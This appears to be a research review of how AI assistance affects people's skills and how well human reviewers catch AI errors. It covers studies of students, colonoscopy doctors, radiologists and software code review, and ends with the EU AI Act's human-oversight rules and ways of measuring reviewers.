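| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
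| Books only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

*Scores with AI are the average for books only plus the estimated effect.*

Students with the ordinary chatbot did much better during practice than students who never had it, but 17% worse on the exam. The hint-giving tutor more than doubled practice scores and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

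Both tools narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice. Bastani and colleagues found no significant narrowing on the exam, so in this case the effect lasted only while students had access to the tools.

When the researchers asked the chatbot for the answer to each problem ten times, it was right 51% of the time. Its mistakes don't seem to explain the exam results, because errors in its reasoning lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a crutch. The students' most common message was a request for the answer.

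Students also misjudged what they had learned. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had done worse on the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done better. If workers make the same mistake, those who most need practice may not realize it.

The two tools differed in how readily they gave answers, and only the tutor had the correct solutions. The experiment therefore shows that a tool's design can prevent the harm, but not which part of the design prevented it.

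### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found losses after only 10 to 15 minutes with a much better model. The researchers ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans and gave some of them a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solution to each problem. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

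In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and the others solved 74%. This comparison is unfair because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants could pass that test with the AI's help. The screening, which also included an attention check, removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it.

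The second experiment screened everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank. People who had used AI solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who hadn't (p = 0.019). They also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped 8% compared with 1%.

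Liu and colleagues asked the people given AI in the second experiment how they had used it. The 61% who mostly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems, and the 27% who wanted hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The other 12% said they hadn't used the assistant, and they solved 89%. The AI can't have caused their lead over the group without AI, so much of that lead probably reflects differences between the people themselves. Such differences probably also explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, even though all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start.

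The drop more likely reflects lower motivation than lost skill, since people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues partly interpret it this way too, suggesting that working alone feels harder once someone has had instant answers. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so an employee with something at stake might recover quickly. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone later that day or week.

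### Doctors who already had the skill

The people in these experiments were learning or practicing, but experts could also lose a skill they already have. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI used here marks suspicious spots on the screen and is not generative.

Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers only the examinations done without AI, by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of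 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The before-and-after comparison had no control group of clinics without the tool, so its result could also reflect other changes between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that other differences between the patients probably remain. She adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, but these are too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

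*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with a similar tool. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
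| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors gained from the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change in those doctors' performance from before they had the AI to after it was taken away. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain or loss, partly because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. That period also began well over a year after the first, and doctors still in training would normally have improved in that time, so they may have learned less than they would have without the AI.

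Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Relying on the software may be a habit that fades once doctors stop using it. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes traveled less across the screen when the software was on, which fits this idea.

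There is little medical evidence that AI either weakens or strengthens doctors' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures, but it studied only six doctors.

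### Why some people keep their gains

Some experiments find that people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some students AI for a study session, then tested everyone without it under supervision. The session alone raised scores by about one standard deviation, and AI added roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but an advantage of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations remained after the researchers excluded those who did.

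*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, reports that students in the AI group who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the AI write text for them lost their gains once the tool was removed. Shen and Tamkin's recordings and Liu and colleagues' survey show the same pattern for explanations and finished answers. In all three cases, people chose how to use the AI, so the difference in results partly reflects differences between the people. The Turkish trial is better evidence that the kind of help matters, because classes did not choose their tutor.

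Effort also helps explain what workers can do without the AI, though time spent is a poor measure of effort. Cruces and colleagues found that heavy AI users remembered more if they took longer over the task. But in Shen and Tamkin's study, the slowest group of developers learned least, because they spent the extra time asking the AI to solve problems for them.

The customer-support workers fit this pattern less easily, because those who copied the AI most closely were the ones who learned. But they saw how a customer reacted to each suggestion they used, unlike a developer who pastes in a working program and moves on.

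The length of time people used AI does not explain why some studies found losses and others found gains. Losses appeared after 15 minutes in Liu and colleagues' experiments and after three months in the Polish clinics, while the support workers' gains during outages grew over about the same period. None of these studies randomly gave some workers AI for a year and then tested everyone without it, and none tested agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause bigger losses because they require even less participation, which is plausible but still a prediction.

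### Where future reviewers come from

People who check difficult work usually learned how by doing easier versions of it. If AI does the easier work, juniors may never learn the skill, a problem some medical researchers call "never-skilling". Firms may also hire fewer juniors, as Hosseini and Lichtinger found among firms that adopted generative AI.

Hiring fewer juniors and teaching them less are effects that multiply. Suppose a firm hires ten junior developers a year, and after six years four of them are good enough to review other people's work. If AI leads the firm to hire only six, and only 30% of them qualify because they learn less, the firm will gain about two reviewers a year instead of four (6 × 0.3 = 1.8). It would not see the drop for the first six years, because the new reviewers would be people it had hired before the change.

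The evidence supports only parts of this argument. Shen and Tamkin's trial shows that AI can reduce what developers learn in an hour, especially about finding errors. Interviews in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) suggest that the same happens in real jobs. Most of the 13 junior developers said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. Almost all now asked the AI about syntax and libraries, and asked senior colleagues only about business rules, the project's conventions and its overall design. These are the developers' own impressions. Seniors who get fewer basic questions may even have more time to teach the harder parts.

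The closest thing to long-term evidence is *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for a pattern in practice records that they associate with AI use, and most users who showed more of it improved more slowly. Users who had competed in elite contests that ban AI were an exception, perhaps because qualifying for such contests weeds out people who let AI do their practice for them. The study is observational, and people who were losing interest may have both used more AI and improved less.

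Juniors who practice less may become worse reviewers years from now, but this is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. The customer-support tool helped new workers improve faster. Juniors could also practice reviewing directly by looking for planted errors in AI-written work, and future AI may need less of the checking people do now. But a firm that waits for proof of a shortage of good reviewers will see it only after several years of hires have missed the practice. Giving juniors some work without AI, and testing them on it, would cost far less than waiting and would show much sooner whether they are learning.

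## How well different people check AI's work

Someone who checks an AI's answers can go wrong by accepting a bad one or by rejecting a good one. When a person sees the AI's answer to every question and then makes the final decision, the result is

accuracy with AI = AI's own accuracy + wrong answers the person corrects − right answers the person spoils

Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right. A novice who would get 60 right alone copies every answer and scores 80, a gain of 20. An expert who would get 85 right alone corrects 14 of the AI's 20 mistakes but changes four correct answers to wrong ones, scoring 90, a gain of only five. On a harder set of 100 questions, where the AI gets just 50 right, a novice who still copies every answer scores 50.

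On the first batch, the novice checks none of the AI's work and still gains four times as much as the expert. A large gain from AI is therefore weak evidence that a worker is good at judging its work.

### When a person improves on the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

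People and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person usually lowered the result. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who outperform an AI overall are also better at telling which of its answers to trust. The combination also did better at creating content than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the average gain on those tasks could be due to chance.

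Most of these experiments used AI from before ChatGPT, and they compared group averages, not individuals. Their main lesson probably matters more now. Combining people with AI worked better when the people started out ahead of it, which should happen less often as AI overtakes people on more tasks.

### Radiologists and a 2019 AI

The fullest evidence on professionals comes from the experiment with 227 radiologists that Martin drew on. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results. The experiment used chest X-rays from past Stanford patients and CheXpert, a 2019 image-recognition model that gives the probability of each condition on a list. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists determined the right answers.

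The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Although seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, it did not improve their average accuracy, and it made them about 4% slower. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw, did make them more accurate.

The average was flat because gains and losses canceled out. AI helped when it gave a condition a very low probability and hurt when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were correctly confident that a patient was healthy. Overall, 48% of radiologists improved with AI.

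Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to predict which radiologists would improve. They used data on how 140 radiologists in the same project assessed 15 findings, such as pneumonia and broken ribs. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the specialists' average on a 0-to-100 scale. Unaided, radiologists were typically off by 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect on individuals ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better.

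Only part of that range is noise. After shrinking the noisy estimates, Yu and colleagues split the radiologists in half by how much they had benefited. The half that benefited most improved by 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

Yu and colleagues found that experience did not explain why some radiologists gained more from AI than others. They tested years in the job, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools, separately and together. Radiologists predicted to gain more, based on all three, improved by 0.07 points, while those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09.

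Skill without AI was no better at predicting who gained from it. Yu and colleagues measured skill and gain on different patients, as Martin did, and found no reliable link. When both were measured on the same patients, weaker radiologists seemed to gain far more, but only because of regression to the mean. Radiologists who were more accurate alone were more accurate with AI. The average error with AI was about 8 points in the most accurate of five groups and about 15 in the least accurate.

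The quality of the AI's prediction mattered much more than any trait of the radiologist. When the prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' view, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by about 17. Predictions that were too high also did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's predictions before they began, but still could not reliably tell bad predictions from good ones.

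Martin's finding that less accurate radiologists gain more conflicts with this less than it seems to. It uses only the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI, and the estimate by Yu and colleagues pointed in the same direction as Martin's. Yu and colleagues did not test whether radiologists knew how accurate they were. Calibration therefore remains the best candidate explanation for who gained, but both analyses use overlapping data about one old model.

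### How radiologists misweighed the advice

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out what the radiologists were doing wrong. They took cases that a radiologist had read both with and without AI, and estimated the equation

log odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds without AI

A perfect reader would give a weight of 1 to both the AI and their own judgment, and would count as evidence only what the AI added to what they already knew. On average, the radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own judgment a weight of 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

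The radiologists also counted the same evidence twice. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist and the AI each estimate a 40% chance after detecting the same faint shadow. If both estimates are based on that shadow, the AI's adds no information and the right answer is still 40%. A radiologist who treated the AI's estimate as entirely new evidence would go up to 80%, because moving from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by six. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would end up at about 53%.

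Double counting explains why radiologists sometimes did worse with the AI. Underweighting the AI can't explain these losses, because in the model, someone who only underweights good evidence moves in the right direction but not far enough. Simply telling the radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore have made some of their mistakes worse, including the one in this example.

The weights are averages, and radiologists varied around them. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. The AI is years out of date. Radiologists might find it easier to work with one that explains itself than with one that only gives a number.

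### Wrong advice from language models

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a similar test in which online participants used a fact-checker built on the language model GPT-4o to help them judge whether statements were true or false. When the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment were less accurate than the AI, so some of them were overruling correct answers.

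The cause was different from the one in radiology. These participants gave the AI about the right weight but were too confident in their own judgment, which fits the evidence on calibration. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best division of work would still leave some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This estimate assumes people would respond to the newer model's stated confidence as they did to the older one's. If it is right, ordinary people can now add almost nothing by checking AI on this task.

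Doctors can be misled by AI's errors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. No doctors worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

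In another experiment, researchers made 30% of an AI's outputs wrong but plausible without telling the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they read the images themselves first, they switched from a correct impression to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). Forming an opinion first seems to have offered little protection, though the two figures measure slightly different mistakes, since the first might include images that radiologists would have misread without AI. Both rates were lower when the AI explained its answer.

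These doctors followed wrong advice, while CheXpert's users gave the AI too little weight. Both findings make sense if people can't tell good advice from bad. Someone who moves partway toward every suggestion will gain too little accuracy from the right ones and lose some accuracy to the wrong ones.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that a South Korean team gave 10 readers a language model's advice on 100 chest scans. The team suggested that expertise may protect against persuasive but wrong reasoning, though 10 readers are too few to settle the question.

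Larger reviews of older, non-generative AI have mixed results. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior clinicians with AI were less accurate than senior ones with AI after the researchers adjusted for the type of scan, but without that adjustment the difference could have been chance. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of 3D breast scans, found no significant improvement from AI for either juniors or seniors.

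A better AI may also make people less careful. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a description of an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters rated 44 job applications for math ability. By that account, recruiters with high-quality AI grew careless, missed some excellent applicants and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI. In the opening formula, a better AI raises the first number but can reduce the number of mistakes people correct.

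### More code than reviewers can read

All of these experiments give people a manageable number of cases. At work, AI output can grow faster than the time available to check it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this with records from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics for engineering teams. The records cover 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the study compared changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them.

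| Measure of code output | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three gains from agents are statistically significant, but for assistants only the gain in commits is significant. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

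Firms did not clearly finish more work after adopting agents. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that engineering teams marked as resolved. Both rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks did not get longer either, based on predictions of how much time each would take an engineer. The counts exclude software that never reaches users, so extra code waiting for review would produce this pattern.

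The records can't show whether reviewers took longer because they were overloaded or because the agents' code was worse. The larger share of changes needing revision suggests that quality played a part. If reviewers had only been short of time, they would probably have made fewer comments, not more.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, follows the gains further down the line. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with people who might secretly be using AI too. These are the multiples for developers who adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent:

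| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it. If the two counted equally, the formula would be

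output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort fixed at 1, raising code from 1 to 2.8 increases output by 24%. Unlimited code would increase it by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with any weights the gain has a ceiling unless people do more at the later stages or AI takes over some of those stages.

Review is only one of those later stages. People also have to decide what to release, and users have to want it. Across four app marketplaces, new apps became more common after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Some of the missing releases may be projects that nobody thought worth finishing.

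### Measuring oversight capacity

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring oversight capacity, which is how much AI output the available people can check at a given rate of catching errors. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

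The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

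For every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, it was now producing 310. The percentages alone don't show how much the number of unreviewed changes grew, so the rough counts below apply them to those totals.

| What a person did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

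The number of reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, barely more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after. Nearly all the additional pull requests received either an approval without comments or no human review, and the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. But the changes had not become easier to read. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and a larger share of pull requests added features or fixed bugs. When people did review AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval and drew about 9% more comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

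He and colleagues measured how much people reviewed, but not how many errors they caught, which is the other half of oversight capacity. The signs they could check were reassuring. Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to open bug fixes than new features soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues can't tell whether human review had been catching few serious problems to begin with, the AI reviewers were catching enough of them, or the defects take longer to show up. They regard their result as evidence only against a sudden drop in quality. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may reach the same point more slowly.

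AI code reviewers are not yet equivalent to human reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. The adopted AI suggestions increased the code's size and complexity more than the adopted human ones did. Human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of back-and-forth with the author on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The number of rounds did not rise at the company He and colleagues studied, so the extra effort may take different forms in different workplaces.

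### Approving and interrupting agents

People also check AI agents while the agents are working. Claude Code normally asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can let it proceed without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for beginners.

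Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which beginners approve each step and experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. That could be skilled monitoring, since someone who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless steps may also approve a dangerous one without checking it.

However, part of the rise in interruptions may come from users turning off approvals. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing one, but with approvals off the only way to stop it is to interrupt, so interruptions would rise even if that person were no better at noticing mistakes. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session, which would leave those whose work suits the agent.

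Interruption rates alone don't show how well people check an agent's work. Researchers would also need to know whether users interrupted when the agent was going wrong, and how often they let a mistake pass. In Anthropic's study of coding expertise, users who understood their task recovered from trouble more often, which gives some support to the skill explanation. But that study ranked people by their grasp of the task, and someone can run hundreds of sessions without knowing much about the code the agent produces. More experienced developers also accepted more of the code that Cursor's agent wrote, but that doesn't show that they checked it well. The evidence so far shows that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience, but it doesn't show that they do it better.

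### Whether the biggest gainers are the best checkers

When an assistant can produce most of a good answer, the people who gain most from it are probably among the worst at checking its work. In the Argentine experiment, less educated participants gained more and were more likely to paste the assistant's text unchanged. Doing that would have failed on the consultants' brand problem.

The evidence from radiology supports a weaker claim. How much radiologists gained from AI had little to do with their skill. But those who read scans best without AI were still the best with it, and a hospital that wanted someone to catch the AI's mistakes would do better to choose a radiologist who is accurate alone than one who improved a lot with AI.

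In software, the people who gain from AI often have someone else check their work. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 86% among managers, many of whom had written little code before, and by 27% to 42% among engineers, depending on rank. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found larger gains among less active developers. Each additional pull request from these people needs a reviewer, usually a colleague who knows the project better. He and colleagues cite research by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, which finds that the ability to evaluate and debug AI's code is concentrated among experienced developers. They also cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which AI-assisted programming left a shrinking group of experienced reviewers with more maintenance work. Many of a company's staff can therefore produce much more while the few people able to check their work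 fall behind.

The two abilities may be more closely linked when people use agents, because a user who understands the problem can both direct the agent and notice when it goes wrong. Calibration, or knowing the limits of your own knowledge, also helps with both, but only to an extent. People who gain by deferring to a better AI will still miss most of its mistakes, because they lack the knowledge to spot them.

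## Designing human review when reviewers differ

Many laws and companies require human review, in which a person checks, approves or corrects AI output before it takes effect. The number of errors caught depends heavily on the reviewer, but few rules account for this.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI. This category includes systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Customer-support assistants and coding agents usually fall outside it, so companies that use them mostly decide for themselves how to check the output.

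The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. It requires a provider (the company that develops the system) to make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

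The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

Neither article applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules, which were due to start that August. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, both articles apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

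The amendments also loosened some requirements. Employers must support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Commission can limit Article 14 for some products if other EU safety law protects people equally well. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so organizations that use those products must still choose competent overseers.

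The two articles don't define competence, set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, or require anyone to measure that share. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found the same gap in the draft law. Technical standards were supposed to supply some of the detail, and in 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to cover human oversight in them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management.

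Companies could therefore formally comply while using reviewers who miss most errors. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that many teams cite an organizational chart as proof of competent oversight. US policy has a similar weakness. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in recent federal and state plans for AI in government, but doubts that it keeps anyone accountable.

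### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, since they follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Second, requiring a human overseer makes it easier for governments to justify using a faulty algorithm, because someone appears to be in control.

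The first flaw comes partly from the arrangement itself. An agency often adopts an algorithm because it does a task better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green would shift responsibility from the individual overseer to the agency. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that its planned human review works, running experiments if no evidence exists. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. An article in The Parliament Magazine similarly argued that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight, but Articles 14 and 26 of the final law do not require them.

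Some researchers think Green's view of people's abilities is too bleak. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the evidence mixed and cite cases in which people caught a machine's errors. Green himself discusses such a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken risk scores.

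Sterz and colleagues ask what an overseer needs in order to prevent harm, and propose four conditions:

- the power to change what the system does or what follows from it
- enough knowledge to recognize a problem and know what to do about it
- control over their own actions, including the ability to keep paying attention
- the intention to prevent harm

A 2018 accident in the United States, in which a self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, shows why all four matter. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. The driver could in principle take control, but had stopped watching the road, and the warning came too late to help.

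The AI Act's rules address the first two conditions, authority and understanding, fairly directly. They do less about attention and motives, which depend on how an employer organizes the work. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. Making reviewers aware of the bias won't help much if their manager judges them by how fast they clear the queue.

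Laux wants institutions designed on the assumption that overseers are fallible, much as democracies use elections and courts because they don't fully trust officials. He distinguishes people who influence a decision before it takes effect from people who audit or correct it afterward. He recommends making some decisions in groups and rotating auditors. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* argues that human oversight is a necessary safeguard but rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgment.

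Both Green and his critics mostly discuss what overseers can do in general. But reviewers vary widely, as the radiologists in the study by Yu and colleagues did even when they used AI. A rule requiring a person to check the output can therefore work in one hospital and fail in another that follows it just as closely. This strengthens Green's case for testing, because an employer needs to know how well its own reviewers perform, not just how well reviewers perform on average.

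### Two reviewers and 50 errors

In this hypothetical example, an AI produces 1,000 outputs a week, and 50 of them contain serious errors. Maya catches 80% of the serious errors in the outputs she reviews, and Tom catches 40% in his.

| Arrangement | Reviews a week | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes half, with 25 errors in each half | 1,000 | 30 | 20 |
| Maya takes a half that contains 40 of the errors | 1,000 | 36 | 14 |
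| Both check everything, and their misses are independent | 2,000 | 44 | 6 |
| Both check everything, and Tom catches only errors that Maya also catches | 2,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Each takes half, but volume rises by 30% | 1,300 | 39 | 26 |

With an even split, Maya catches 20 errors and Tom catches 10. If the company can tell which outputs are riskier and sends those to Maya, she catches 32 and Tom catches 4 of the remaining 10. The company catches 6 more errors without either reviewer working more.

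But this works only if the company correctly identifies both the riskier outputs and the better reviewer. If it mistakenly gives Tom the risky half, he catches 16 of its 40 errors and Maya catches eight of the other ten. Together they catch 24, fewer than if the work were split at random.

Having both reviewers check all 1,000 outputs catches the most errors, but Maya could catch 40 of the 50 by herself if she had time to check every output. Tom's 1,000 reviews would add only four more if his misses are unrelated to hers, and none if he catches only the obvious errors that she also catches. If he were good at spotting exactly the kinds of error she misses, the pair could catch all 50. When choosing a second reviewer, it therefore matters more whether that person catches errors the first reviewer misses than how many they catch in total.

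The AI Act requires a double check in one case. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognizes faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Laux notes that the law gives no reason why biometrics in particular needs two people, and suggests that the aim may be to guard against bad motives. Working separately stops one reviewer from copying the other, but both see the same suggested match, so the same misleading resemblance may fool them both.

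The table's last row assumes that Maya and Tom do 30% more reviews as carefully as before. If they have time for only 1,000 reviews and the company releases the other 300 outputs unchecked, 35 errors get through instead of 26.

### What has been tested

Employers can improve on the even split in several ways. Experiments have tested some of them, while others rest mainly on reasoning or evidence from related situations.

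| Measure | How far it has been tested | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing reviewers with planted errors | Tested as a way to measure people, proposed as a routine check | Trials with doctors and radiologists |
| Sending work to reviewers by measured skill | Proposed | Radiologists who were accurate alone were also accurate with AI |
| Asking for a judgment before showing the AI's answer | Tested | Little difference among radiologists |
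| Limiting workloads | Proposed | Records of code review |
| Giving reviewers structured aids | Partly tested | Explanations helped radiologists, but results for confidence scores are inconsistent |
| Running automated checks first | In use, but not compared with human review alone | Records from one software company |

### Measuring reviewers

An employer can measure how many errors each reviewer catches by mixing outputs with known mistakes into the normal work. It then removes any that get through. The trial of Pakistani doctors, who had all taken a course on AI, shows that planted errors can reveal a weakness that training has not removed. It did not test whether regular checks of this kind make people more careful over months of work.

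Auditing a sample of approved work is simpler but slow, because real errors are rare. With the even split in the example, about 1% of the outputs Maya approves still contain a serious error, compared with 3% of those Tom approves. An auditor who rechecked 100 of each would expect to find about one error in Maya's sample and three in Tom's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

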